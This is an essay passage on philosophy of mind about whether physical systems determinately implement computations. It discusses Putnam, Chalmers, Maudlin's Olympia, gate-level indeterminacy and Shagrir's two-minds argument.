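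He therefore adds a condition on inputs and outputs. This has little effect if we may map inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. We could treat a thin layer at the wall's surface as its keyboard and screen, and group the states of that layer in Putnam's way. The condition is much stronger if it specifies physical types of input and output. A wall doesn't respond to keystrokes by displaying text, so it doesn't run a word processor, however we map its internal states.

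Requiring the right input-output behaviour still leaves the inside of the machine almost unconstrained. Chalmers showed that a system with that behaviour implements every automaton that shares it, provided the system also has a dial and a memory of its inputs, such as a tape recorder. With these additions, a machine that sorts lists by one method would also count as sorting them by all the others. Sprevak notes that Peter Godfrey-Smith later obtained a similar result from weaker assumptions. Putnam had already concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, because only outward behaviour would distinguish one mind from another.

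To restore the internal structure, Chalmers replaces finite-state automata with *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of components $[S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n]$. The rules give the new value of each component, which can depend on the old values of all of them and on the inputs. Consider two components, X and Y, where X takes Y's old value and Y takes the opposite of X's old value:

$$[0,0] \to [0,1] \to [1,1] \to [1,0] \to [0,0].$$

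If we treat each pair as a single state, this is a loop of four states, and we can use Putnam's recipe to find it in any rock. Chalmers instead requires each component of the list to correspond to an *independent* component of the physical system. So one part of the rock must correspond to X and another to Y, and each must change in response to the other according to the rules. This blocks Putnam's step of grouping states of the whole rock.

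### Whether the conditions block enough

The argument now depends mainly on the word "independent". Sprevak shows that without it, using a list gains us nothing, because we can always code the list as a single number, such as $2^{S_1} \times 3^{S_2} \times 5^{S_3} \cdots$, and treat the result as an ordinary automaton.

Chalmers proposes that independent components must occupy different regions of space. Sprevak argues that this excludes some real computers, such as early machines that stored data as pulses travelling through the same tube of mercury and differing only in their timing. He also thinks the proposal is too permissive. Several neighbouring regions of a rock are each open systems, so by Putnam's theorem each implements any automaton we like. If we treat whatever happens at the borders between them as their inputs and outputs, the regions seem to form a combinatorial-state automaton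 of our choosing.

This argument is less complete than Chalmers's own result about clocks and dials. Sprevak says it is not hard to extend the construction to transitions that don't occur, but he doesn't do so. Each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of states its neighbours might be in, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. Sprevak has shown that "independent" needs a better definition, but not that every rock meets the condition. Matthias Scheutz criticised Chalmers's account in the same year, and Hemmo and Shenker cite him for the point that almost every physical process implements every finite computation unless a theory adds constraints.

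Sprevak also doubts that a list of components captures everything that matters about a computation. A Turing machine has a tape that holds its data and a head that controls what happens to the data. When we translate the machine into a combinatorial-state automaton, tape and head become entries in one list, and the distinction between data and control is lost. A functionalist who thought experience depended on such a distinction would need further conditions on implementation.

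### Machinery that never moves

The tea fails Chalmers's conditions because of what it would have done with other inputs. Critics object that experience can't depend on things that never happen. Campero and colleagues summarize the objection by saying that computation, unlike consciousness, is "counterfactually loaded."

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, develops it by arguing that three claims are inconsistent:

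- Any system that runs a certain program on certain data has a certain experience, such as a toothache, while it does so.
- No system has that experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- What a system experiences at a time depends only on its physical activity at that time, so an object that doesn't interact with it can't make a difference.

Maudlin imagines Klara, a clockwork computer that runs the program and stores its data in a row of water troughs, with full and empty standing for the two binary values. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them on one particular run, and uses pipes to link troughs where she visits the same address twice. A simple arm can then move from left to right, filling and emptying the troughs exactly as Klara would. The arm doesn't respond to the data, so it isn't really computing anything.

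Maudlin then adds the missing counterfactuals. Each trough gets a float that would move if the water level differed from its level on the original run. A chain connects each float to a complete copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds still in the state Klara had reached at that point. If a level differed, the float would pull out the block and that copy would take over. The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, therefore runs the program. But when it runs on the original data, the floats and the copies of Klara stay still, and nothing important moves except the arm.

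If running the program is enough to produce a toothache, Olympia has one. But the idle copies do nothing, so the arm should have the same toothache without them, even though the arm alone doesn't compute. Maudlin also imagines the chains slowly rusting. Once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, Olympia no longer runs the program, so her toothache should stop, although none of the moving parts behaves any differently. Maudlin says that, for all he knows, water troughs could feel pain, so his argument doesn't rely on ruling that out.

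Bishop reaches the same conclusion with a series of robots looking at a bright red square. The first robot runs a full program. In each later robot, an engineer replaces one more branching rule with the single transition that the actual input triggers, until only the trace is left. If the final robot has no experience, then the experience of red must fade or vanish somewhere along the series, even though each change removes only instructions that the robot was never going to use. This is a particular problem for a functionalist who accepts the determinacy premise, because removing one unused branch would have to make the difference between some experience and none.

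Functionalists could answer that Olympia's physical activity does differ from the arm's, because different counterfactuals are true of it. Maudlin responds with the example of a pinball machine. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes where it would have gone after a different push, but doesn't change anything that happens on its actual path.

A more promising response is to deny that experience depends only on current activity and say that it also depends on how the system is organised, including any idle parts. Maudlin thinks this contradicts what we know about brains. Suppose a brain is recorded twice and every neuron fires in exactly the same way both times, but between the recordings a surgeon cuts a connection that was idle throughout both. The functionalist has to allow that the experiences might differ. How serious this objection is depends on which computation matters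 for consciousness. If that computation leaves out fine detail, cutting one unused connection may make no difference to whether the brain implements it.

A functionalist can also deny that Olympia runs the program. She counts as being in a given state if either the arm is over a certain trough or a freed copy of Klara is in that state. On the original run, the position of one arm stands in for every component of Klara's internal state, which seems to violate the requirement of independent components. This reply would answer the Olympia case, but not the cut connection or Bishop's robots, which involve unused parts without grouping states in this strange way.

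Bishop also considers Peter Fletcher's objection that giving the right answer for one string of letters isn't enough for a machine to *recognise* strings, because recognition depends on what it would do with others. Bishop replies that recognition is a functional property but experience is not. Functionalists hold that experience is functional too, so his series of robots is a better argument than this reply.

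None of this supports the observer version, because whether Olympia's chains would break is an objective fact. Maudlin allows that the right counterfactual structure may be necessary for a mind, as long as active causal processes support it.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In a March 2026 paper published by Google DeepMind, Lerchner gave a new version of Searle's conclusion. He argues that physical processes are continuous but computation needs a finite set of meaningful states, so something has to divide the continuous process into those states. He thinks only an "active, experiencing cognitive agent" can do this. He calls this agent a mapmaker, and computation a "mapmaker-dependent description". He allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

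Anyone who maps a circuit's voltages to truth values must decide which voltages to group together and how to label each group. Bishop compares two engineering conventions that differ in both respects. In TTL, a common type of logic circuit, 0 volts means "false" and +5 volts means "true". In RS-232, a standard for sending data along cables, −15 to −3 volts means "true" and +3 to +15 volts means "false". If the voltage on a wire alternates between 0 and +5, the TTL reading is false, true, false, true. Under RS-232, the +5 readings are false and the 0 readings have no value.

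*From Maps to Metabolism*, by Bishop and S. J. Nasuto, defends Lerchner against theories that tie computation to physical mechanisms. Some of these theories use natural selection to determine what an evolved mechanism computes. Bishop and Nasuto accept that evolution narrows the possibilities, but they argue that one mechanism with one evolved function still fits several incompatible computational descriptions, depending on how we divide its states. They add that two physically different systems running the same computation share only an abstract type, and that a mapmaker must identify which systems belong to that type.

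The point about types seems mistaken. Being round is also an abstract type, and it takes a person to classify two coins as round, but the coins were round before anyone classified them. Something can belong to a type without anyone identifying it as a member.

### From labels to implementation

In Bishop's example, a chess program can play against a human opponent, or an artist can connect it to a strip of coloured lights so that each piece on the board sets the colour of a lamp. *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that apart from human practices there is no fact about what the program is doing. People do decide whether the states stand for chess pieces or colours, but the program goes through the same transitions in both cases. Since the states of an automaton have no meaning beyond the rules that connect them, the example describes one computation with two uses.

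The same is true of labels, as we saw with the warming rock. Swapping 0 and 1 matters only if we describe computations in terms of truth and falsity, as when a single gate computes either "and" or "or" depending on which voltage counts as true. According to a footnote in the same paper, a more complex system allows fewer consistent readings, although we must still choose a voltage convention. That limit is hard to reconcile with the reductio, in which a cup of tea can run any computation. The gates of a real circuit fix how voltages are grouped, so we can choose only the labels, whereas Putnam's recipe lets us regroup the states however we like.

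Lerchner's argument is stronger than this because it concerns grouping. Even so, choosing a threshold voltage is something like setting a thermostat to 20 degrees. Once someone has set it, the heating comes on without anyone interpreting the temperature. A transistor likewise responds to one range of voltages and not to another, whether or not anybody is watching. Writing about measurement, Hemmo and Shenker make the similar point that a physical device can be sensitive to some features of its surroundings and not others without a mind choosing between them. Ma and Kanai's reply to Lerchner also bases the grouping on a system's own causal structure.

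Bishop and Nasuto distinguish signals, which are physical states that cause other physical states, from symbols, which have meanings. They allow that operations such as "and" and "or" can combine physical signals. A computational functionalist can accept everything they say about symbols and hold that consciousness depends on the organisation of the signals. To rule out this position, they would need to show that the organisation exists only for an observer, and the fact that symbols exist only for an observer is no evidence that the organisation does.

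Sprevak notes that if the mapping relation depended on minds, implementation would too, and that philosophers haven't settled what sort of relation it is. But we also use mappings in measurement, for instance when we assign numbers to lengths. Unless computation is special in some way, an argument from mappings alone would imply that the length of a table also depends on observers.

A transistor's sensitivity to high and low voltages groups its states in a way that doesn't depend on an observer, but there may still be other such groupings. Hemmo and Shenker argue that nothing in the system itself makes any of them the one correct grouping. They think this remains true on stricter accounts of implementation, including Chalmers's, and that a computation can be singled out physically only if mental kinds are identical to physical kinds.

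## Indeterminacy that remains when implementation is strictly defined

Chalmers designed his conditions on implementation to exclude cases like a cup of tea that matches the run of a robot's program only because someone groups its states after the fact. An ordinary logic gate meets these conditions. It would respond reliably to every combination of inputs, including any it never receives, and its inputs and outputs are plain voltages. But there can still be more than one answer to what the gate computes.

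### One gate and two truth tables

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Low is 0.2 to 0.7 volts, high is 1.0 to 1.5 volts, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To turn this into a truth table, we must decide which range stands for 1 ("true") and which for 0 ("false").

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
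|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes, since nothing about the gate favours either. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

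One reply is that the gate computes "AND or OR" and nothing more specific. Fresco and colleagues think this gives up too early for neuroscience, where researchers want to know which function explains an animal's behaviour, but a computational functionalist may find it adequate. We can describe the gate without labels by saying that one of its two values comes out only when both inputs have that value. This description is true on both readings and captures everything about how the gate's states depend on one another. So this kind of indeterminacy threatens computational functionalism only if experience also depends on the labels.

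Two functions are *duals* if swapping 0 and 1 throughout the table for one gives the table for the other. AND and OR are duals, but some functions are their own duals. NOT, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and swapping the symbols leaves its table unchanged. Such functions escape the indeterminacy, and so does any circuit whose components all compute functions of this kind. They become very rare as the number of inputs $n$ increases. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions from $n$ binary inputs to one binary output, and $2^{2^{n-1}}$ of them are their own duals, so the share that escapes is

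$$p_n = \frac{2^{2^{n-1}}}{2^{2^n}} = 2^{-2^{n-1}}.$$

That is a quarter of the functions with two inputs, one in 16 with three inputs, and one in 65,536 with five. A typical neuron has several thousand inputs. Fresco and colleagues use the result to answer the objection that indeterminacy affects only small and uninteresting systems. They also prove a version for circuits, but only for a special collection with one circuit for each function or pair of duals. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover circuits in general.

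The theorem is less worrying for functionalists than it sounds. Evolution doesn't select functions at random, so we can infer little about the functions brains compute from the share of all possible functions that have a second reading of this kind. Adding inputs makes a second reading more likely, but a function still has only one dual, and the second reading is just the first with its symbols swapped.

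### A neuron that adds or multiplies

Labels also matter in systems whose states vary continuously. Suppose a box outputs the sum of its two input voltages, so that inputs of 1 and 2 volts give 3 volts. If each voltage stands for the number of volts, the box adds. But if each voltage stands for 2 raised to that number, the inputs stand for 2 and 4, the output stands for 8, and the box multiplies. A slide rule multiplies in the same way, by adding lengths marked on a logarithmic scale.

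Fresco and colleagues find a biological example in the locust. A neuron called the lobula giant movement detector helps the insect escape from approaching objects. Its firing rate rises as the object gets closer and then falls, and the peak comes a fixed delay after the object reaches a certain angular size on the retina. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues investigated whether the neuron adds signals for the object's angular size and velocity or multiplies them. They found that adding the two couldn't reproduce the firing rates they measured. Their evidence suggests that the neuron's branches compress the incoming signals roughly logarithmically, the compressed signals add up where the branches meet, and the site that starts the neuron's spikes roughly exponentiates the sum. In an idealised form,

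$$e^{\log a + \log b} = a \times b.$$

The neuron as a whole therefore multiplies. But according to Fresco and colleagues, the junction where the signals meet is like the box, and taken by itself it adds as much as it multiplies. The mechanisms on either side of it use the multiplication, and other mechanisms could use the addition, perhaps at the same time. They speculate, without offering evidence, that brains save resources by reusing their parts this way.

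There is also a risk of regress, because if the mechanisms around the junction compute too, what they compute may be indeterminate. Fresco and colleagues accept that in some cases we may be able to say what a part computes only relative to one reading of its surroundings. A functionalist can point out that the junction's physical behaviour is the same on either reading. The example gives neuroscientists good reason to look beyond a single component, but it doesn't suggest that the junction has two causal structures.

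### Devices with three voltage bands

Indeterminacy in how voltages are grouped is harder to dismiss than indeterminacy in how they are labelled. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, in which a device distinguishes low (1–3 volts), middle (3–5 volts) and high (6–10 volts) voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If low always means 0 and high always means 1, the only remaining choice is whether to group the middle band with low or with high.

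| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Middle grouped with high | Middle grouped with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle | low | middle | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle | middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle | high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
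| high | middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

All nine rows fit OR under one grouping and AND under the other, and both groupings are consistent with how the device's output depends on its inputs.

AND and OR are duals, however, so a functionalist who ignores labels could say that the device has the same two-valued pattern on both groupings. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, use a device that avoids this reply. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case:

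| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | middle | 1, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Grouping middle with high gives OR again, while grouping middle with low gives exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. No relabelling turns XOR into OR, because XOR gives each value for two of its four input pairs, while OR gives one value for three pairs and the other for one. So the device really has two different causal patterns.

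The only other way to put three bands into two groups is to group low with high. This fails because two low inputs give an output inside the group, while two high inputs give an output outside it. So the physics allows only two two-valued tables. This is far less indeterminacy than Putnam claimed, since his recipe would let us find any automaton in any rock, but it remains under a strict definition of implementation. Papayannopoulos and colleagues say the different groupings satisfy Chalmers's added constraints.

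They call indeterminacy about grouping "functional" and indeterminacy about labelling "interpretative", and argue that either can occur without the other. A two-band gate may have only one natural grouping, but an engineer can still use it as an AND gate or an OR gate. A three-band device might have two workable groupings that each give a function that is its own dual, so its grouping would be indeterminate even though swapping the labels would not change either function.

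A functionalist who ignores labels and appeals only to causal structure still faces the problem of grouping, because different groupings give different causal structures. The indeterminacy also remains if the relevant computation is a method rather than a function, as most functionalists hold. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that different functions always require different methods, so a device that is indeterminate between two functions is also indeterminate between methods.

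Groupings can also differ in how much detail they keep. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output voltage is the product of its input voltages. For example, two inputs between 0.8 and 0.9 volts give an output between 0.64 and 0.81. If we distinguish only between voltages above and below 0.5, the device is an AND gate (or an OR gate, with the labels swapped). If we keep the exact voltages, it is a multiplier. The OR and XOR groupings, by contrast, are equally coarse, so we couldn't choose between them by preferring more or less detail.

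### What counts as the system

So far we have assumed that we know where a device ends and which of its wires are inputs and outputs. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* (Percy, 2024) argues that to say which algorithm a physical system runs, we have to choose its boundary, then which features inside the boundary count as inputs and outputs, and then what the states of those features mean. Choosing what the states mean involves labelling them and also some grouping, such as deciding whether a middle value counts as 0 or 1.

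Percy's example for inputs and outputs is a circuit that adds two binary digits. One output wire is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the other, which carries a digit to the next column, is 1 only when both are. Someone who uses only the first wire has an XOR gate, someone who uses only the second has an AND gate, and someone who uses both has an adder. If we hold one input at 1, the first wire reverses the other input and the second wire copies it.

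It may also be unclear what counts as an input. Fresco and colleagues cite Daniel Dennett's point that a change in temperature or humidity could be either an input to a machine or mere interference. An artefact's designer can settle which it is, but nobody designed the brain. They use the point against the suggestion that noise in the brain cancels out indeterminacy. If anything, noise may leave it indeterminate how many inputs a neural circuit has.

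To show that the system's boundary is a choice too, Percy imagines a blind person who types a maths question into a laptop. The screen displays the question, and a robot reads it, works out the answer and speaks it aloud. We can treat the laptop as the system, with the keyboard as input and the screen as output, or we can include the robot, so that the output is speech. A single computation can combine electrical signals, light and sound, because the laptop may already use magnetic storage and fibre optics alongside its electrical circuits.

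Percy describes such boundaries as dependent on an observer, but the laptop and the larger system that includes the robot both exist whichever one we talk about. The example does show that computational functionalism needs an account of which overlapping systems have experiences.

This leads to a trilemma. Computational theories of consciousness promise three things, according to Percy:

- *causal relevance*: the computation that makes a system conscious also makes a difference to what it does
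- *substrate neutrality*: any material with the right causal structure will do
- *assignment discrimination*: only a modest share of physical systems are conscious

Percy thinks every way of fixing the boundary endangers at least one of them. If every boundary counts, a person and a nearby river form a larger system that contains the right computation, because they affect each other. There would then be countless conscious systems around each person, and we would lose assignment discrimination. If only a special physical feature, such as quantum entanglement, can bind a conscious system together, we would give up some substrate neutrality, because a computer can simulate entanglement without containing any. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by how far a system's causal structure is unified. Among overlapping systems, it counts only the one with the highest score as conscious.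 Percy objects that having the highest score has no effects beyond those the mechanisms already have, which threatens causal relevance. The theory also counts some very simple things, including protons, as dimly conscious.

The obvious reply is that the person and the river aren't jointly conscious just because the person is. Only the part that carries out the computation would count as conscious. Percy finds this reply risky because brains grow, change and contain redundant parts without losing consciousness. Functionalists would therefore have to explain why some additions to a conscious system leave it conscious and others don't. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that no explanation is possible.

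Percy doesn't claim to have refuted computational theories either. A computation that suffices for consciousness might be so intricate that it is rare in nature, even in very large systems. A billion grains of sand on a flat surface can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but can support only a modest number of causal mechanisms. So theorists would have to specify a candidate computation in detail and investigate which physical systems run it. Percy also suggests that they might accept that consciousness is nearly everywhere, and give up assignment discrimination to keep the other two.

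### How reliable is reliable enough?

In all of these cases, the system clearly meets the conditions for more than one computation. The vagueness version of the argument needs a case where it is unclear whether the system meets the conditions at all. Chalmers's definition allows for such cases because it requires a system in one state to go on to the right next state in "all (or perhaps most)" situations, and leaves open whether to exclude extraordinary circumstances. He calls these conditions "much less vague" than others philosophers have used, which allows that they are still somewhat vague.

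The word "most" would be hard to remove, because if a computer had to work in every possible situation, nothing physical would implement anything. A laptop keeps working if we carry it into the next room but not, as Percy remarks, if we move it to the centre of the sun. So we need to limit the situations that count, and there seems to be no exact temperature above which a failure stops counting against implementation.

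Consider an AND gate that gives the wrong output with probability $p$, whatever its inputs. At $p = 0$ it is a perfect AND gate. At $p = 0.5$ its output is random and independent of its inputs. At $p = 1$ it is always wrong, so it is a perfect NAND gate, whose output is low only when both inputs are high. If $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5 by a millionth at a time, the gate stops implementing AND somewhere along the way, but no single step seems to make the difference. Although $p$ has an exact value at every step, there is no clear answer to whether that value is low enough for the gate to implement AND.

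How low the error rate needs to be also depends on the length of the program. If errors are independent and each step has probability $p$ of one, the chance of getting through $N$ steps without an error is $(1-p)^N$. With one error per million steps on average, the chance of a perfect run is 99.9% for a thousand steps, 37% for a million, and about 1 in 22,000 for ten million. We might allow a few errors in longer runs, but then we have to say how many.

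Speed raises a similar difficulty. A rule such as A → B says which state comes next but not how soon. When the output of the gate with the 0.2–0.7 and 1.0–1.5 volt bands rises from low to high, it passes through the gap between 0.7 and 1.0 volts, where it doesn't stand for anything. That hardly matters if it crosses in a nanosecond. But if we keep slowing the gate down, its output will eventually spend most of its time in the gap, and new inputs will arrive before the gate has finished responding to the last ones. Again, there is no obvious point at which it stops being an AND gate.

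The strength of counterfactual connections can vary gradually too, even if the actual activity stays the same. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Someone splits every component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. No current was crossing the dividing plane, so the currents flow as before. But a blockage in one half can no longer divert current into the other, and Bostrom argues that one computer has become two. He then supposes that the insulation is at first too thin to block anything and gradually thickens, and he models it as a device that lets a signal through with probability $P$. At $P = 1$ there is one computer, and at $P = 0$ there are two. He argues that some systems with unreliable components would have a fractional number of experiences. This is an alternative to calling them borderline cases, though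 it is hard to imagine what a fraction of an experience would be.

The failing gate and the AND/OR gate need different remedies. Engineers can settle whether the failing gate counts as an AND gate by agreeing that an AND gate may fail at most 1% of the time, but this doesn't settle whether a perfect gate computes AND or OR. They can settle that by agreeing that high voltage means 1, which still leaves open how often a gate may fail. Epistemicism is also more plausible for the failing gate. An epistemicist can say that there is an unknowable highest error rate for an AND gate, but it would be much stranger to say that there is an unknowable fact that high voltage means 1.

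### From gates to brains

Bostrom observes that a single logic gate's computation is far too simple to produce experience. So an indeterminate gate matters to the argument only if it can be part of a larger system whose computation is indeterminate in a way that affects consciousness.

The labelling of a whole computer is as indeterminate as that of a single gate. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout the computer, every AND becomes an OR, every stored 0 becomes a 1, and the whole description still fits. In both cases, this is a problem only for theories on which consciousness depends on what a system's states represent.

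Grouping carries over less easily to a general-purpose computer. The device described earlier computes OR or AND depending on whether we group middle with high or with low, so a network made up entirely of these devices is all ORs on one grouping and all ANDs on the other. But a general-purpose computer also needs inverters, which turn high into low and low into high. If middle is grouped with high, an inverter computes NOT only if a middle input gives a low output. If middle is grouped with low, a middle input must give a high output. No inverter can do both, so on at least one grouping it has no consistent two-valued table. We could try changing the grouping each time a signal passes through an inverter, but this fails if an inverted signal and an ordinary one arrive at the same gate.

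So a brain or a computer could contain many parts with rival groupings and still have no rival grouping as a whole. Some systems do have rival groupings as a whole, such as one Shagrir has described that implements two automata at once. But this has to be shown for each system, and the locust neuron doesn't show it for brains, because the example concerns one part of one cell and the indeterminacy is about labels.

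Vagueness carries over much more easily. Unreliable parts don't always make an unreliable machine. If three copies of a gate each fail independently with probability $p$ and the machine goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong result is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

assuming that the vote itself never fails. For $p = 1\%$ this is about 0.03%. So a machine may clearly implement its program even if it is borderline whether its individual gates are good enough. But if the error rate of every gate rises towards 50%, voting stops helping, because the majority of three coin tosses is just another coin toss. Somewhere before that, the machine stops running its program. More copies make the borderline region narrower, but no finite number of them removes it.

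A functionalist could build the error rates into the computation. A gate that fails 1% of the time would then perfectly implement a gate with a 1% chance of error, so it would not be a borderline case. But the functionalist would have to say which error rates are compatible with consciousness. An exact cut-off would need explaining, as the 93% cut-off for a reliable circuit did, and a vague one would mean that consciousness has borderline cases.

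## Whether several computations would mean several minds

The multiplicity version of the argument works only if a single computation fixes a system's experience. A functionalist can reject this and say that a system implementing two consciousness-relevant computations has two minds. If one computation corresponds to seeing red and the other to seeing green, then one mind sees red, the other sees green, and there is no further question about which colour the system sees, so the determinacy premise stands. This reply doesn't help with the vagueness version, because a worn circuit can be a borderline case of implementing its only relevant computation.

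Chalmers's sufficiency claim implies that each relevant computation would suffice for a mind, which suggests that a system implementing several of them would have several minds. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir treats this implication as a reason to doubt the sufficiency claim.

### One chain of gates, two automata

Shagrir's example uses two kinds of gate with three voltage bands: low (0 to 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Gate P works like the device described earlier. It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise, so it computes AND if only high counts as 1, and OR if middle counts as 1 too. Gate S outputs high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise, so it computes AND whether or not middle counts as 1.

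A chain of four P gates is therefore four ANDs on one reading and four ORs on the other. We can't turn it into AND-OR-AND-OR by changing the reading from gate to gate, because a given voltage has to count as the same digit everywhere. But Shagrir gets that pattern by building the chain S-P-S-P. Here is a possible run, in which each gate receives the previous gate's output and one new input:

| Gate | Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 1 means over 5 volts | If 1 means over 2.5 volts |
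|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3, 4 | 3 | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | 3, 1 | 3 | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| S | 3, 7 | 3 | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | 3, 1 | 3 | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

The chain meets Chalmers's conditions on implementation, since its gates are as reliable as ordinary ones and each gate in the automaton corresponds to a separate physical gate. The groups are ranges of one physical quantity, unlike a collection of unrelated states of a rock. Shagrir also considers a stricter account by Matthias Scheutz, on which a system implements only automata no more complex than the one that captures its whole causal structure. For P, that automaton is a three-valued gate, and anything that implements the three-valued gate also implements AND and OR.

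With 3 volts on both inputs, the S gate computes 0 AND 0 under one interpretation of the voltages and 1 AND 1 under the other. Shagrir infers that a system could run two copies of the same automaton in different states at the same time.

He claims that we could build two automata of any complexity in this way, though he says he has no mathematical proof. But another gate he describes, which is supposed to compute XOR on one reading and NAND on the other, doesn't compute NAND. If both its inputs are at 3 volts, its output is between 2.5 and 5 volts, which counts as 1 on the reading where NAND requires 0. No other choice of outputs would help, because NAND has the same problem as NOT, which we saw an inverter can't compute on both readings. If a gate computes NOT or NAND on one reading, the best it can do on the other is an output that never changes.

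A fourth voltage band would solve the problem. For one automaton, the top two bands would count as 1, and for the other, the second and fourth bands would. The voltage on each wire would then carry a separate digit for each automaton, and we could design every gate to compute any function of the first digit and any other function of the second. Two automata of any complexity could therefore share all their wires. But the machine begins to look like a cable carrying two telephone calls, and one of the groups consists of two separated bands, which Shagrir had avoided.

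### Shagrir's charges and Chalmers's answer

If each of these automata suffices for a mind, the sufficiency claim implies that the machine has two minds. Shagrir says that if they are copies of one automaton in different states, the machine might contain one experience of a wholly red ball and another of a wholly blue ball. He doesn't claim that either mind has contradictory experiences or is aware of the other.

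In a 1996 passage that Shagrir quotes, Chalmers accepted that "a given physical hunk of matter can be associated with more than one mind", and suggested that a powerful future computer running two complex AI programs might be an example. His example is less extreme than Shagrir's, since two programs on a computer usually have their own areas of memory. But it is hard to see why sharing wires should matter if the two automata can change state independently.

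Shagrir replies that the result is more damaging than Chalmers thinks. He argues, among other things, that it raises many epistemological problems, because the additional minds would be deluded and epiphenomenal, meaning that they would have no effects. A mind that sees blue when the ball is red would be wrong. If the machine's arm moves only when a voltage exceeds 5 volts, a mind on the other reading could decide to move the arm while the arm stays still. People might also wonder whether they are such minds themselves.

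It is uncomfortable to accept that the extra mind would be deluded. But a brain kept alive in a vat and fed false signals would also be deluded, and few people reject a theory of mind because it allows for one. The worry would be serious if deluded minds were common, but Shagrir himself allows that physical systems may often implement only one automaton of a given complexity. The extra mind's states would also affect one another, because the difference between 2 volts and 3 volts changes what later gates do. The extra mind would lack the right control over a body, but so does a completely paralysed person.

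Shagrir also claims, in the abstract of a companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), that the result undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. This seems too strong. Two machines in the same physical state would each have the same pair of minds, so fixing the physical facts still fixes the mental facts. Elsewhere he claims, more carefully, that the result threatens the idea that supervenience is a relation of *dependence*. One physical state goes with two experiences, so the state alone doesn't seem to explain either. Chalmers can answer that each experience depends on a different physical fact about the state. For example, a wire at 3 volts is above 2.5 volts and below 5 volts, and each of these facts helps make up a different causal pattern.

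Chalmers's answer doesn't meet the remaining objection, that the sufficiency claim can't provide conceptual foundations for the computational science of the mind. To explain why the arm moved, a psychologist needs the automaton connected to the arm. If the machine implements another automaton just as fully, the psychologist can't determine from implementation alone which one to use. But this objection applies to Chalmers's account of explanation in cognitive science, and someone could accept it and still hold that both automata are conscious.

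### An argument from one's own case

In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023), the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica argues that if a computer has a mind at all, it has a vast number of contradictory minds.

The argument uses a theorem about programs that keep their input in memory and run alongside a clock. With $n$ bits of input there are $2^n$ possible runs. Two runs never merge, because each preserves its own input, and no run returns to an earlier state, because the clock keeps changing. We can therefore relabel the states so that one entire run represents another, and the program's rules still hold. Stoica concludes that a computer processing one input is equally processing all the others.

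He illustrates this with a program for fairly dividing three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, 60 cents in total. The program checks only the split that puts every coin on one side, which gives a difference of 60 cents between the sides. A mathematical transformation then converts this result into the result for any other split. For the fair split, with the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin on one side, it gives a difference of 0.

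But the transformation contains the values of the coins and the new split. Here it subtracts 60, twice the value of the coins that change sides, so it does the calculation supposedly hidden in the program. Stoica anticipates a similar objection, and replies that the transformation works directly on the result, without undoing the program and running it again. That is true, but it doesn't show that the program did the calculation. He also accepts that reading off all $2^n$ results takes time proportional to $2^n$.

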